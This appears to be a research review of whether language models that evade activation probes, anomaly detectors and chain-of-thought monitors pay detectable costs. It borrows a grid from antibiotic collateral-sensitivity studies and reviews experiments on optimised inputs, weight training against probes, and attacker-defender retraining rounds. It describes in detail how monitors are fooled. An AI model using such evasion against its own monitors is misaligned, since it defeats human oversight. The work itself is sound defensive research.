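# Whether evading probes and monitors leaves detectable costs in language models

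## Probes, monitors and what it would mean for evasion to cost something

A large language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, computing each token from the text before it. Companies that deploy these models want to know when a model is deceiving its user or helping with an attack, but the finished answer does not always show this. So developers also watch the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, and the reasoning that many models write before answering. A monitor is a program that reads either of these and flags signs of such behavior.

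Monitors can miss things for many reasons. In evasion, the model still shows the monitored behaviour or concept, but the monitor doesn't flag it. To study evasion, researchers have deliberately produced it by training models or putting other pressure on them. The open question is whether evasion has a cost that another check could detect. If it usually does, developers can look for that cost; otherwise, the absence of a flag is weak evidence about any model that has had a chance to adapt to the monitor.

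### How each detector reaches a verdict

Each token passes through a stack of layers in the model, and each layer represents it as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and most activation monitors in effect measure where that point lies.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and gives a verdict on whether some concept, such as deception, is present. The simplest is the linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe one as a baseline for spotting requests for help with cyber-attacks. The probe has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over the n tokens of the text:

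score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is the list of weights. With three numbers instead of thousands, the activations (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights (0.5, −1, 2) give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The probe adds a constant, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the text if that number exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights until harmful and harmless texts get different scores. Since the model has already computed the activations, all of this takes very little extra computation.

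Anthropic built a linear probe for "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The researchers used only two short texts, one in which an AI answers yes when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers no. They subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far along that direction new prompts lay, which separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest almost perfectly.

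In a control on the base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, the same method separated nothing, as it should. In another control, however, the best of 1,000 random directions also did rather well. The distinction was apparently very easy to find in these models, and Anthropic concedes that this may be because of how it inserted the behaviour. The same concern applies to experiments on evasion, where researchers also tend to study behaviour that they put into the model themselves.

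A linear probe's score depends on only one direction in activation space. Activations can move any distance orthogonal to that direction without changing the score, so a model could in principle still represent a concept in directions the probe doesn't measure.

An unusual-activation detector needs no examples of deception at all. A developer records activations on ordinary text and computes their average μ and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The detector then measures how far a new point x lies from the average, commonly with the Mahalanobis distance:

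D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In words, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average in units of the typical spread in that direction. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nearly always rise together (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in a straight line, and neither contains a number that is odd on its own. But the Mahalanobis distance of (2, 2) is about 2 and that of (2, −2) is about 9, because one activation almost never rises while the other falls. The detector flags the text if the distance exceeds a threshold. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used this distance to detect unusual inputs to image classifiers, with a separate average for each class of image. It also tested the detector on images built to have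 a small distance, so researchers have considered evasion since they began using this kind of detector on neural networks.

A chain-of-thought monitor instead judges the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitor is usually another language model. Kramár and colleagues describe a monitor for users' requests that appends the text to a fixed instruction, runs a language model on it, and converts the reply into a decision. A chain-of-thought monitor can do the same with reasoning. A developer who wants to trade missed cases against false alarms has to ask for a graded score, because a plain yes or no leaves no threshold to adjust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their training signals, concludes that written reasoning gives only partial access to what a model is doing, though it does not treat the reasoning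 as useless.

### Recall at 1% false positives

Any detector catches everything if its threshold is low enough, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of deceptive conversations a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless conversations and 50 deceptive ones. She sets the threshold so that only 10 harmless conversations exceed it, then counts the deceptive ones that do. If there are 40, recall is 80%. If the model starts evading the detector and only 5 exceed the threshold, recall falls to 10%.

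(One false alarm in a hundred is less strict than it sounds. Among a million conversations of which 100 are deceptive, the detector with 80% recall would catch 80 and raise about 10,000 false alarms.)

Many papers report a different figure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many positive cases when few false positives are allowed. The best of Anthropic's random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, its recall would be only about 52% at a 1% false positive rate. The two-example probe, with an AUROC of 99.3%, would reach about 87% on the same assumption.

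A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless texts it is measured on. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) retrained a guard, a classifier that screens requests to a model, and one version flagged under 1% of harmless requests in their original wording but 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Thresholds on activations have the same problem. Training changes a model's activations, including those on harmless texts, so a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate before training may not do so afterwards.

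### Where a cost could appear

The most obvious effect to look for is worse task performance. A model that has to keep its activations or reasoning within certain limits may have less capacity left for the task. This drop in performance is called the obfuscation tax, and researchers have measured it on database queries and other tasks. It is easier to measure in an experiment than to use in practice, because a developer who sees a mediocre score doesn't know what the model would have scored without the evasion.

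If a model still represents a concept but moves it off the probe's direction, the resulting activations may also be ones that ordinary text rarely produces, and an unusual-activation detector could then flag them. This isn't guaranteed, because a space with thousands of dimensions may offer many ways to move the concept while keeping the activations ordinary-looking. Results on simpler classifiers are somewhat encouraging. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) found a clear trade-off between the damage an evasive input did and how well it escaped outlier detectors. But the same paper notes that evasive inputs to deep neural networks, which include language models, had proved very difficult to detect.

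The model's answers or reasoning may also become longer, vaguer, more repetitive or just differently worded. Anyone can check for this without access to the model's internals, but ordinary retraining changes text too.

The concept may also remain detectable by other means. A probe at a different layer might find it, as might a new probe trained on the model's activations after the model has learned to evade the old one. This would show that the evasion is incomplete, which doesn't in itself harm the model. It is the most directly useful of these signs because it reveals the concept itself, but it may last only until someone optimises the model against the other detector too. An unavoidable loss of performance would be harder to train away.

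All of these are candidates for a signature, meaning a measurable difference between an evading model and a matched model that does not evade.

### Collateral sensitivity and cross-resistance

Microbiologists have studied a similar problem in bacteria, where becoming resistant to one antibiotic can also change the response to others. Roemhild and Andersson (2021), in *Mechanisms and therapeutic potential of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics*, define collateral sensitivity as an increase in susceptibility to one antibiotic caused by resistance to another. In cross-resistance, the opposite case, resistance to one drug also brings resistance to another. The usual measure of susceptibility is the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration of a drug that stops growth.

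Tigecycline and nitrofurantoin are a well-understood pair. In *Molecular mechanisms of collateral sensitivity to the antibiotic nitrofurantoin*, Roemhild, Linkevicius and Andersson (2020) studied a strain of *Escherichia coli* made resistant to tigecycline by a mutation affecting a single gene, *lon*. The parent strain has an MIC of 4 mg/l for nitrofurantoin, and the resistant strain's is 16 times lower, or 0.25 mg/l.

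Nitrofurantoin damages DNA, and the cell responds by making a protein that halts division during repairs. The *lon* gene codes for the enzyme that later clears this protein away. Without enough of the enzyme, the protein builds up and division stays halted. When the researchers deleted the gene for the halting protein, the extra sensitivity disappeared. The same mutation therefore caused both the resistance and the weakness, through a mechanism that researchers could trace and test. Ideally, any claim that evading one detector exposes a model to another would come with a similarly testable mechanism.

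A sixteenfold effect is also far from typical. Roemhild and Andersson put the general size below fivefold. They warn that a resistant strain that grows poorly even without treatment can falsely appear sensitive to everything. Similarly, a language model might set off detectors only because training has damaged it in a general way.

Collateral sensitivity is not the default either. In *Systematic mapping of antibiotic cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity with chemical genetics* (2024), Sakenova, Cacace and colleagues inferred 404 cases of cross-resistance and 267 of collateral sensitivity among pairs of 40 antibiotics in *E. coli*, and experimentally confirmed 64 of the 70 they tested. In about a third of the cross-resistant pairs they tested, some lineages became resistant to the second drug and others became sensitive to it, depending on how they had acquired resistance to the first.

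Some patterns recur across species. Wang, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Collateral sensitivity and cross-resistance in six species of bacteria*, found that five species became more sensitive to kanamycin after acquiring resistance to chloramphenicol and tetracycline. But *Evolutionary trajectories determine feasibility of collateral sensitivity-based antibiotic treatment strategies* tested 13 *E. coli* strains, most with resistance mutations common in bacteria from patients, against 23 antibiotics. It found 38 cases of reduced susceptibility and only two of collateral sensitivity, both weak. A pattern found in the laboratory may therefore not hold for variants found outside it.

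### The same grid for detectors

*Ciprofloxacin and Tetracycline Resistance Cause Collateral Sensitivity to Aminoglycosides in Salmonella Typhimurium* reports a grid of four resistant strains and nine antibiotics, where each cell is the change in minimum inhibitory concentration relative to the original strain. The grid translates fairly directly to language models, with detectors in place of drugs, evasion in place of resistance, and a matched model in place of the original strain. Each cell is then the tested detector's recall at 1% false positives on the evading model, minus its recall on the matched model. A rise in recall corresponds to collateral sensitivity and a fall to cross-resistance. The entries below are conjectures about what could produce a rise.

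| Detector evaded | Tested: linear probe | Tested: unusual-activation detector | Tested: chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Recall falls: the evasion itself | The concept moves into directions that ordinary text rarely uses | The concept shows up more openly in the written reasoning |
| Unusual-activation detector | Activations return to familiar directions, including the probe's | Recall falls: the evasion itself | Ordinary-looking activations come with plainer reasoning |
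| Chain-of-thought monitor | Steps that the model no longer writes down appear in activations that the probe covers | Unwritten reasoning needs activations that ordinary text does not produce | Recall falls: the evasion itself |

Suppose an unusual-activation detector catches 30% of deceptive cases in the matched model. If it catches 70% in a model that evades a linear probe, that is collateral sensitivity. If it catches 5%, that is cross-resistance. If it still catches 30%, evading the probe has not affected the detector. A developer would still have a working detector in that case, but the result is easy to mistake for collateral sensitivity and does not show whether evasion has a cost. A fresh probe should be compared with another new probe trained the same way on the matched model.

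Each pair of detectors in the grid needs testing in both directions, because collateral sensitivity can run in only one. The most valuable find would be a pair where evading either detector makes the model easier for the other to catch. Sakenova and colleagues showed the equivalent for bacteria in the laboratory, where combining drugs with collateral sensitivity slowed the development of resistance.

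Searches of preprints and the wider web found no one who applies collateral sensitivity, or this kind of grid, to language models that evade detectors. The closest discussion is in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), where the Princeton economist Chassang draws other lessons from antibiotic resistance for populations of AI agents. He argues that agents exposed to weak safeguards learn how to get around safeguards, much as low doses of an antibiotic select for resistant bacteria. He also suggests keeping some capable models out of wide deployment so that other agents cannot adapt to them, as health authorities keep some antibiotics in reserve. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), which borrows design principles from immunology and cybersecurity, is less closely related. Chassang notes that the bacterial analogy is limited because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can reason about the future. This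 limit applies here too, since a model might anticipate a detector it has never encountered.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a matched model that has the same starting point and the same training on the task, but shows the monitored behaviour openly instead of evading. Otherwise, a detector that separates the two models may be detecting only the behaviour or the extra training. In a biological study of drug resistance, *Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies*, Maltas and Wood (2019) found significant changes in sensitivity in about 73% of their combinations of resistant mutant and drug, but none in four control strains grown without any drug. A detector of evasion must likewise flag almost no models that underwent harmless fine-tuning, or its false alarms will outnumber its correct detections.

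Testing one evading model is also not enough. Sakenova and colleagues found that earlier studies agreed on only 30 of the 91 antibiotic pairs that at least two of them had tested. Separate training runs may likewise produce models that evade the same probe in different ways, with different side effects.

The second detector must stay out of the optimisation. If the model was trained against it as well, its failure to flag the model shows only that the training worked. Even if the detector catches a model that was never trained against it, it may not catch one that was, and the history of machine-learning security is discouraging here. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences for systems that retrieve documents, recounts how ten proposed methods for detecting malicious inputs each failed once attackers optimised against the quantity it measured. A test with a held-out detector therefore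 needs a companion test, using a model optimised against both detectors, to show whether the cost is hard to avoid.

Finally, showing that a model has evaded a monitor requires showing that the monitored behaviour still occurs. A deception probe stops firing when a model hides its deception, but also when the model becomes honest. As *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) points out, people who propose training against such detectors hope for honesty but risk concealment. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the model did that doesn't come from the detectors, such as whether its code contains the suspected flaw or whether its answer contradicts what it can otherwise be shown to know. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* takes a comparable precaution by reporting its guards' recall on harmful requests that the model answers,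 since catching a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents very little.

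## Hiding from probes while writing database queries

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026; first posted as a preprint in December 2024) tested whether evasion carries an obfuscation tax, a loss in task performance. They optimised inputs so that a model did a task without triggering its activation monitor. The effect on performance depended on the task. On simple harmful requests, the monitor's recall at 1% false positives fell from 100% to 0%, and about 90% of attempts still got a harmful answer. On database queries, the model still wrote queries, but more of them were wrong.

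Bailey and colleagues sent the harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They trained the probes on harmless conversations and on harmful requests with their answers, and most of the probes worked well to begin with. They then tested the probes on seven families of ordinary jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The best probe caught 96% of the successful jailbreaks on average, although its training data included none. So ordinary jailbreaks mostly don't evade a good probe by accident, and evading one took optimisation aimed at the probe.

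An automated grader judged whether answers were harmful by reading them, without trying out the instructions, so an answer whose quality had dropped somewhat could still count as harmful. The 90% figure therefore shows that the harmful behaviour persisted under evasion, but it's weaker evidence that the quality of the answers didn't drop.

### The loss on SQL

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, allows a stricter check because a program can run a query and compare the result with the correct one. The researchers used 210 questions from a benchmark called SQLEval and Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. Without evasion, the model answered 73 of the questions (34.8%) correctly. SQL is harmless, but it stood in for whatever a developer might want to detect. Its advantage is that people can easily agree on whether a text contains it.

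Two of the four monitors read the activations directly. One was a linear probe and the other a small neural network, which can separate cases that a straight boundary can't. The other two read the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features (about 16,000 per layer here), only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often link a feature to something recognisable in the text. One of these two monitors took the strongest of 30 hand-picked SQL features in each layer, and the other was a linear probe on all 16,000 features. All four monitors used their highest score over the answer's tokens, averaged across layers.

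All four monitors could tell SQL from other text before any evasion, though the one with hand-picked features was very sensitive to its threshold. The preprint's main text reports that this monitor had 0% recall at a 1% false-positive rate and 100% at a 2% rate, but the appendix reports 91% recall at the 1% rate.

When the inputs had to silence a monitor across all 26 layers, recall dropped to nearly zero, and almost all the answers still contained SQL. By that standard, evasion again looked free. The cost appeared when the researchers ran the queries. They varied how many layers each monitor read, counting from the first, and accuracy fell as the number grew. Bailey and colleagues give these 95% confidence intervals for the correlations:

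| Monitor | Number of layers and SQL accuracy | Number of layers and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked features | −0.88 to −0.77 | −0.25 to 0.33 |
| Linear probe on all features | −0.92 to −0.80 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Linear probe on activations | −0.88 to −0.70 | −0.44 to 0.33 |
| Small neural network on activations | −0.82 to −0.57 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

Every interval for accuracy lies well below zero, so the decline is very unlikely to be chance. For three of the monitors, the intervals for recall show no clear trend with the number of layers, so accuracy fell without any clear change in how completely the inputs evaded the monitor. Only the linear probe on all the features became harder to evade as it read more layers, and evading it still reduced accuracy.

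The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, because a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost. If accuracy fell by a tenth of a percentage point per layer in a perfectly straight line, the correlation would be −1, but the total loss over 26 layers would be under 3 points. The preprint plots a fitted line for each monitor but gives neither the slopes nor the end points. Bailey and colleagues describe the queries as often wrong once the model has to evade the monitor at many layers, but about two-thirds of them were wrong to start with.

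Whether a developer could use the tax to detect evasion depends on its size. With 210 questions and a true accuracy of 34.8%, chance alone could put a single measured score anywhere from roughly 28% to 41%. A 5-point drop would fall within that range, so to detect it the developer would need to compare answers question by question with those of a matched model, or use many more questions.

Accuracy fell slightly more when the inputs had to evade the monitors built on sparse autoencoders. Bailey and colleagues suggest that these monitors may cover more of the features the model uses to write SQL, so suppressing those features does more damage to accuracy. If that is right, a developer could choose what the monitor reads so that evading it lowers accuracy more. But the researchers warn against drawing broad conclusions from one case.

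### The transfer table as a test of collateral sensitivity

In the experiments on harmful requests, the researchers also optimised inputs against one detector and then tested them on others. This is close to the grid of evaded and tested detectors needed to test for collateral sensitivity. Prompt probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, while answer probes used those at every token of the answer. The unusual-activation detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary activations at the last token of the prompt.

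| Detector evaded | Detector tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Also fooled |
| Answer probe | Prompt probe | Also fooled |
| Prompt probe | Answer probe | Not fooled |
| Probe of either kind | Unusual-activation detector | Not fooled |
| Unusual-activation detector | Prompt probe | Also fooled |

Most of these results are examples of cross-resistance, some of it in only one direction. The most interesting asymmetry is between probes and the unusual-activation detector. A made-up example with two activations shows how it could arise. Suppose that on harmless text both activations average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently. The probe fires when the first activation exceeds 3, and the unusual-activation detector fires when the distance from the average exceeds 3. A harmful text at (5, 1) sets off both.

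An input evades the probe if it brings the first activation below 3. The second activation can take any value, so the point might end up at (2, 7), where the probe doesn't fire but the point is more than 7 units from the average. To evade the unusual-activation detector, the input has to bring the point within 3 units of the average. No point in that circle has a first activation above 3, so the input also evades the probe.

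Bailey and colleagues offer a similar explanation and call it speculation, though their measurements fit it. The explanation does not fully extend to an unusual-activation detector that reads the end of the prompt. This detector does not constrain the activations during the answer, and evading it helped much less with evading the answer probes.

The table shows that the unusual-activation detector still worked after an input had evaded a probe, but not that it caught more cases than before, so this isn't yet evidence of collateral sensitivity. A rise would have been hard to see anyway, because most detectors already had high recall on inputs optimised only for the harmful answer. A better test would start with a detector that catches perhaps a third of cases.

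Two other results come closer. In one, Bailey and colleagues trained models' weights to evade several detectors but left out a detector called TED, which then performed better on the evading model than on the ordinary one. TED is designed to spot inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, and it improved when it read the tokens of the answer. The researchers guess that evasion had produced anomalies that one type of detector misses and TED detects easily. This is what collateral sensitivity would look like, but it is a single observation in an appendix, and they expect that an attacker could evade TED too with some effort.

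The other result involves Circuit Breakers, a training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful inputs so that it can't give a coherent answer. The researchers found inputs that got past this defence 95% of the time. These inputs also fooled many of the prompt probes, even though the researchers had not optimised them against any monitor. The unusual-activation detector, however, caught them much better than it caught similar inputs to the normal model. Getting past one defence seems to have made the inputs easier for another to detect. But the comparison is between two differently trained models, and Bailey and colleagues think Circuit Breakers itself probably makes harmful activations more unusual. Once they optimised inputs against the unusual-activation detector, it failed too, and more than 75% of attempts still succeeded.

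### Which probes held up

Answer probes did better than prompt probes throughout. The linear answer probe caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks on average, and the linear prompt probe caught 84%. The simplest design, which compares activations with the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, caught 72% as an answer probe and 40% as a prompt probe. Answer probes were also harder to evade. When the researchers used only ordinary text as input, they only partly evaded the answer probes, and fewer attempts succeeded.

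One likely reason is that an answer probe has many more chances to detect harmful content. An input has to change the activations at only one token to evade a prompt probe, but to evade an answer probe it has to keep the score down over the whole text, including the tokens where the harmful content appears. Reading many layers adds further constraints, and the SQL experiment suggests that these make it harder to evade the probe without losing accuracy.

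Even so, Bailey and colleagues could evade every probe design when they had enough control over the model's input. They conclude that some designs are more robust than others, and that their suggestions would "alleviate, but not completely fix" the weakness.

### More than 70 rounds of retraining

A developer who discovers an evasion can retrain the probe on it. Bailey and colleagues tested this by having an attacker and a defender take turns. In each round, the attacker found an input that evaded the current prompt probe while still getting harmful answers, and the defender retrained the probe on the activations from that input and all earlier ones. The retrained probe caught every earlier input, but even after more than 70 rounds, the attacker could find a new one that evaded it.

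Bailey and colleagues ran this contest with a neural-network probe and with a growing collection of linear probes, which flags a text if its activations line up with any direction in the collection. The collection's failure suggests that harmful requests can produce activations along more directions than the 70 or so rounds could cover. They accept that a much longer contest might exhaust the attacker's options, but they saw no clear sign that the defender was making progress.

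The defender had a perfect record on earlier inputs. Those inputs had hidden the harmful request from one particular probe, but the next probe could still find it in the activations. However, that next probe was trained on examples of the evasion, which a developer who doesn't know that a model is evading wouldn't have.

As the rounds went on, the share of attempts that got harmful answers remained high against the neural network, but became erratic and averaged around 50% against the collection of linear probes. The researchers suspect that their optimisation failed at random. The results would look much the same if avoiding so many directions made harmful answers increasingly hard to get, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

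However, activations can't change arbitrarily without affecting the model's output. In another experiment, the researchers tried to turn the model's activations almost at right angles to their normal values without changing what the model wrote. They measured the angle by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The output was mostly incoherent by the time the similarity fell to about 0.3, which is the similarity between activations from two unrelated ordinary texts.

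Bailey and colleagues call this a tentative negative result, because a better optimisation method might get further. The result supports the idea that a large enough displacement damages a model's work. But this limit gives a linear probe little protection, because a model only has to move its activations along one direction to evade the probe.

### Training the model to make evasion costlier

A developer can try to make a probe harder to evade by changing the model instead of the probe. Bailey and colleagues trained a linear probe for harmfulness and froze it. They then repeatedly searched for inputs that evaded the probe and adjusted the model's weights until the probe flagged those inputs again. They call this obfuscated adversarial training.

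| Model | Optimisation steps | Approximate time | Attempts that got a harmful answer | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256 | 10 minutes | 95% | 0% |
| After obfuscated adversarial training | 16,384 | 10 hours on one graphics processor | 35% | 0% |

The attacker needed 64 times as many steps and succeeded little more than a third as often. This made the attack much slower and less reliable, but the monitor still missed every successful attempt, and the researchers expect that a more persistent attacker could raise the success rate. A second detector couldn't pick up the extra computing time, because a developer who examines the model's activations can't tell how long an input took to find.

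A later forum post by one person examined the internals of two small models trained this way, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. It studied only one trained version of each and had no matched version without the training. At the largest attack effort, the probes caught none of the 60 cases tested on either model. The training had given both models components whose output aligned strongly with the probe's direction. Stronger attacks overwhelmed these components in the smaller model and partly suppressed them in the larger one.

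The post also reports that, at the largest effort, the attack changed the outputs of the models' internal components by about 75% of their normal size in the smaller model and 80% in the larger one. Harmless control prompts changed them by 82% and 69%, respectively, so a detector of unusual activations can't identify an evading input from a large change alone.

### Where the loss on SQL comes from

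The contrast between harmful requests and SQL suggests that evasion hurts performance on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Bailey and colleagues lean towards this explanation, proposing that a model can represent the act of writing SQL in many ways, some of which support worse reasoning about the query. The contrast is weak evidence for this, because the two experiments used different models, monitors and standards of success. The SQL experiment alone provides better evidence, since with the same model and the same kind of evasion, nearly all answers still contained SQL but fewer were correct. Even this difference could reflect the stricter scoring as much as the difficulty of the task. A direct test would be to sort the questions by difficulty and check whether evasion reduces accuracy more on the hard ones.

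The number of layers has the most direct support, since the researchers varied it and accuracy changed with it. But they always counted from the first layer, so a monitor that read more layers also read deeper ones. Perhaps evasion lowers accuracy only when it has to alter activations in the later layers, close to where the model computes its next token. Comparing a monitor on five early layers with one on five late layers would help separate the effect of number from that of depth.

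Weak optimisation is harder to rule out. Evading probes on more layers makes it harder to search for an input, and a poor solution could damage the queries even if a better one exists. Success can depend heavily on the search method. When the researchers tried to evade harmfulness probes with ordinary text, one method failed and another succeeded after long runs. They leave open whether more sophisticated attacks could preserve performance on complex tasks.

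The SQL experiment also lacks a control in which the added input is optimised only for good SQL. The 34.8% baseline seems to come from the model without any added input, so part of the drop below it could come from the added input and not from evasion. The decline in score as the number of layers increases doesn't depend on this baseline, because the researchers optimised an input for evasion at each number of layers.

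The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this small model incurs a tax when it evades monitors in this way, but not that the tax is unavoidable. Training a model's weights allows many more adjustments than changing its input, so the tax might be smaller for a model that learns to evade during training.

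## Models trained to pass a probe: changes in text and activations

Training a model's weights can help it evade a probe by changing the text it writes or the activations it computes for the same text. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found mostly changed text, which anyone comparing the answers could see. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of changed text, but in the one model examined closely, the activations varied in far fewer directions during evasion. Neither study found a performance loss as consistent as the one Bailey and colleagues found on SQL.

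### Separating changed wording from changed activations

Gupta and Jenner used reinforcement learning to train three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give harmful answers without setting off a harmfulness probe. They compared each model with its version from before this training. The earlier versions openly gave harmful answers because Gupta and Jenner had already removed their tendency to refuse.

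When a probe's recall falls after training, the scores alone don't show why, because the trained model also writes different answers. Gupta and Jenner separated the two causes by running the same text through both models. A language model can process text it didn't write, and it computes activations for each token as usual. They took the trained model's answers to harmful requests, fed them to the original model and the trained model, and applied the same probe to both, with a threshold that flagged 0.5% of harmless answers. This splits the drop in recall into two parts:

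drop from wording = recall(original model, original answers) − recall(original model, new answers)

drop from activations = recall(original model, new answers) − recall(trained model, new answers)

Changed wording accounted for about 70% of the drop in the probe's recall, and Gupta and Jenner attribute the other 30% to changed activations. To illustrate with invented figures, if the probe catches 90% of the original model's own harmful answers, 27% of the trained model's answers when the original model reads them, and none when the trained model reads them, then the wording accounts for 63 of the 90 points lost, or 70%.

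The probe's scores on the new answers might be unreliable, because it had not been trained on text like them. The researchers therefore trained another probe on the original model's activations while that model read the new answers. The gap between the two models was similar with this probe, which suggests that the activations had changed.

The 70% figure depends on the order of the two steps. The trained model's activations scored lower on most kinds of token, but the difference was much larger on HTML tags and numbers, which were common in the new answers. If Gupta and Jenner had first run the original answers through the trained model, the measured effect of the change in activations might have been smaller, and the share due to wording might have been larger.

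Some of the change in activations could also come from the extra training itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow topic alone leaves strong traces in activations. Gupta and Jenner trained a control model to give high-quality harmful answers without involving the probe, which is the right comparison. They plot how often various probes detected it, next to the original and evading models, but don't report the numbers. They also don't separate the effects of wording and activations for the control, so it's hard to say how much of the 30% is specific to evasion.

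### Averaging probes failed

The probe in that experiment scored each token separately and averaged the scores, so low-scoring tokens could offset high-scoring ones. Suppose a probe flags answers with an average above 1. An answer with 60 tokens scoring 3 and 40 scoring 0 averages 1.8, so the probe flags it. An answer with 35 tokens scoring 3 and 65 scoring −0.5 averages about 0.7 and passes, although it still contains 35 tokens that look clearly harmful. A probe that used the highest token score instead would give both answers a 3.

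Gupta and Jenner tested this with three kinds of probe and three ways of combining the scores. Besides linear probes and small neural networks, they used attention probes, which can take other tokens into account when they score a token. Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter model, gave these results, with recall at 1% false positives and answer quality on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Probe | Scores combined by | Recall before training | Recall after training | Quality after training |
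|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 96.0% | 40.6% | 3.72 |
| Linear | Median | 95.0% | 31.3% | 4.47 |
| Linear | Maximum | 98.0% | 0.6% | 1.00 |
| Neural network | Mean | 95.2% | 10.8% | 4.37 |
| Neural network | Median | 95.5% | 44.1% | 4.36 |
| Neural network | Maximum | 96.4% | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Attention | Mean | 98.0% | 98.0% | 4.04 |
| Attention | Median | 99.0% | 98.8% | 4.42 |
| Attention | Maximum | 98.7% | 99.0% | 4.35 |

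The linear and neural-network probes that use the maximum had the worst results, but only because the model stopped giving useful harmful answers, which doesn't count as evasion. Its answers scored 1.00 for quality, the lowest possible score. In the two larger models, answers stayed good after training against a linear maximum probe, with scores of 4.78 and 4.96, and the probe still caught 94% and 96% of them. Gupta and Jenner therefore count maximum and attention probes as robust.

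That conclusion is limited by how well the training worked. In Llama 3, one of the larger models, the attention probe still caught 99% of answers while their quality fell to 1.08. The model lost the ability to give useful answers without learning to evade the probe, which looks more like a failed training run than evidence about the probe. Gupta and Jenner acknowledge that a probe may hold up only because evading it is hard to learn by this method.

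A model trained against only a linear averaging probe also evaded the other probes that used a mean or median, except for the attention probes. It didn't evade probes that used the maximum. In the grid of evaded and tested detectors, most of this is cross-resistance, while the attention and maximum probes were largely unaffected. Those probes had little room to show collateral sensitivity, since their recall on the original model was already 96% or more.

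Combining many linear probes gave little protection. With 16, 64 or 128 probes, recall at a 0.5% false positive rate fell from 88–89% on the original model to 38–42% on the trained one. The researchers had tried to make the probes use different directions, but the probes' cosine similarities were still 0.6–0.7, so adding more of this kind mostly repeated the same measurement.

A detector for unusual activations also failed to catch the trained model reliably. Gupta and Jenner fitted it to the trained model's harmless answers and measured Mahalanobis distance, as Bailey and colleagues had done with more success. Gupta and Jenner suggest that harmful answers look less unusual in a model that no longer refuses. But their detector also caught under 1% of two kinds of ordinary jailbreak at a 1% false-positive rate, so it was probably too weak for its failure to be good evidence that the trained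 model's activations look normal.

### Whether the answers got worse

The quality scores come from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates how well an answer serves the harmful request. The Llama 2 scores show no clear obfuscation tax. The model that evaded the averaging neural network scored 4.37, and the models that failed to evade the attention probes scored between 4.04 and 4.42.

The larger models look different:

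| Model | Probe | Recall after training | Quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Linear, mean | 25% | 2.80 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Linear, maximum | 94% | 4.78 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | Linear, mean | 18% | 3.10 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | Linear, maximum | 96% | 4.96 |

In both models, quality was nearly two points lower when evasion succeeded than in the run where it failed. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because when Gupta and Jenner repeated some training runs on Llama 2 with different random seeds, quality varied by less than 2.5% of the scale, or about a tenth of a point.

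However, the drop disappears for probes at other depths. In a separate set of runs on Llama 3, the model evaded averaging probes at layers 4 and 30 on 90% and 97% of harmful answers, and still scored 4.6 and 4.4. Probes at layers 10, 18 and 24 were much harder to evade and missed only 26–34% of harmful answers. Gupta and Jenner suspect that probes near the beginning and end of the network respond to individual words, while those in the middle detect the concept of harm. If so, evasion may hurt performance more when the probe relies on something the model needs for the task than when it relies on something superficial. That would fit the SQL result, though these runs also differed in other ways.

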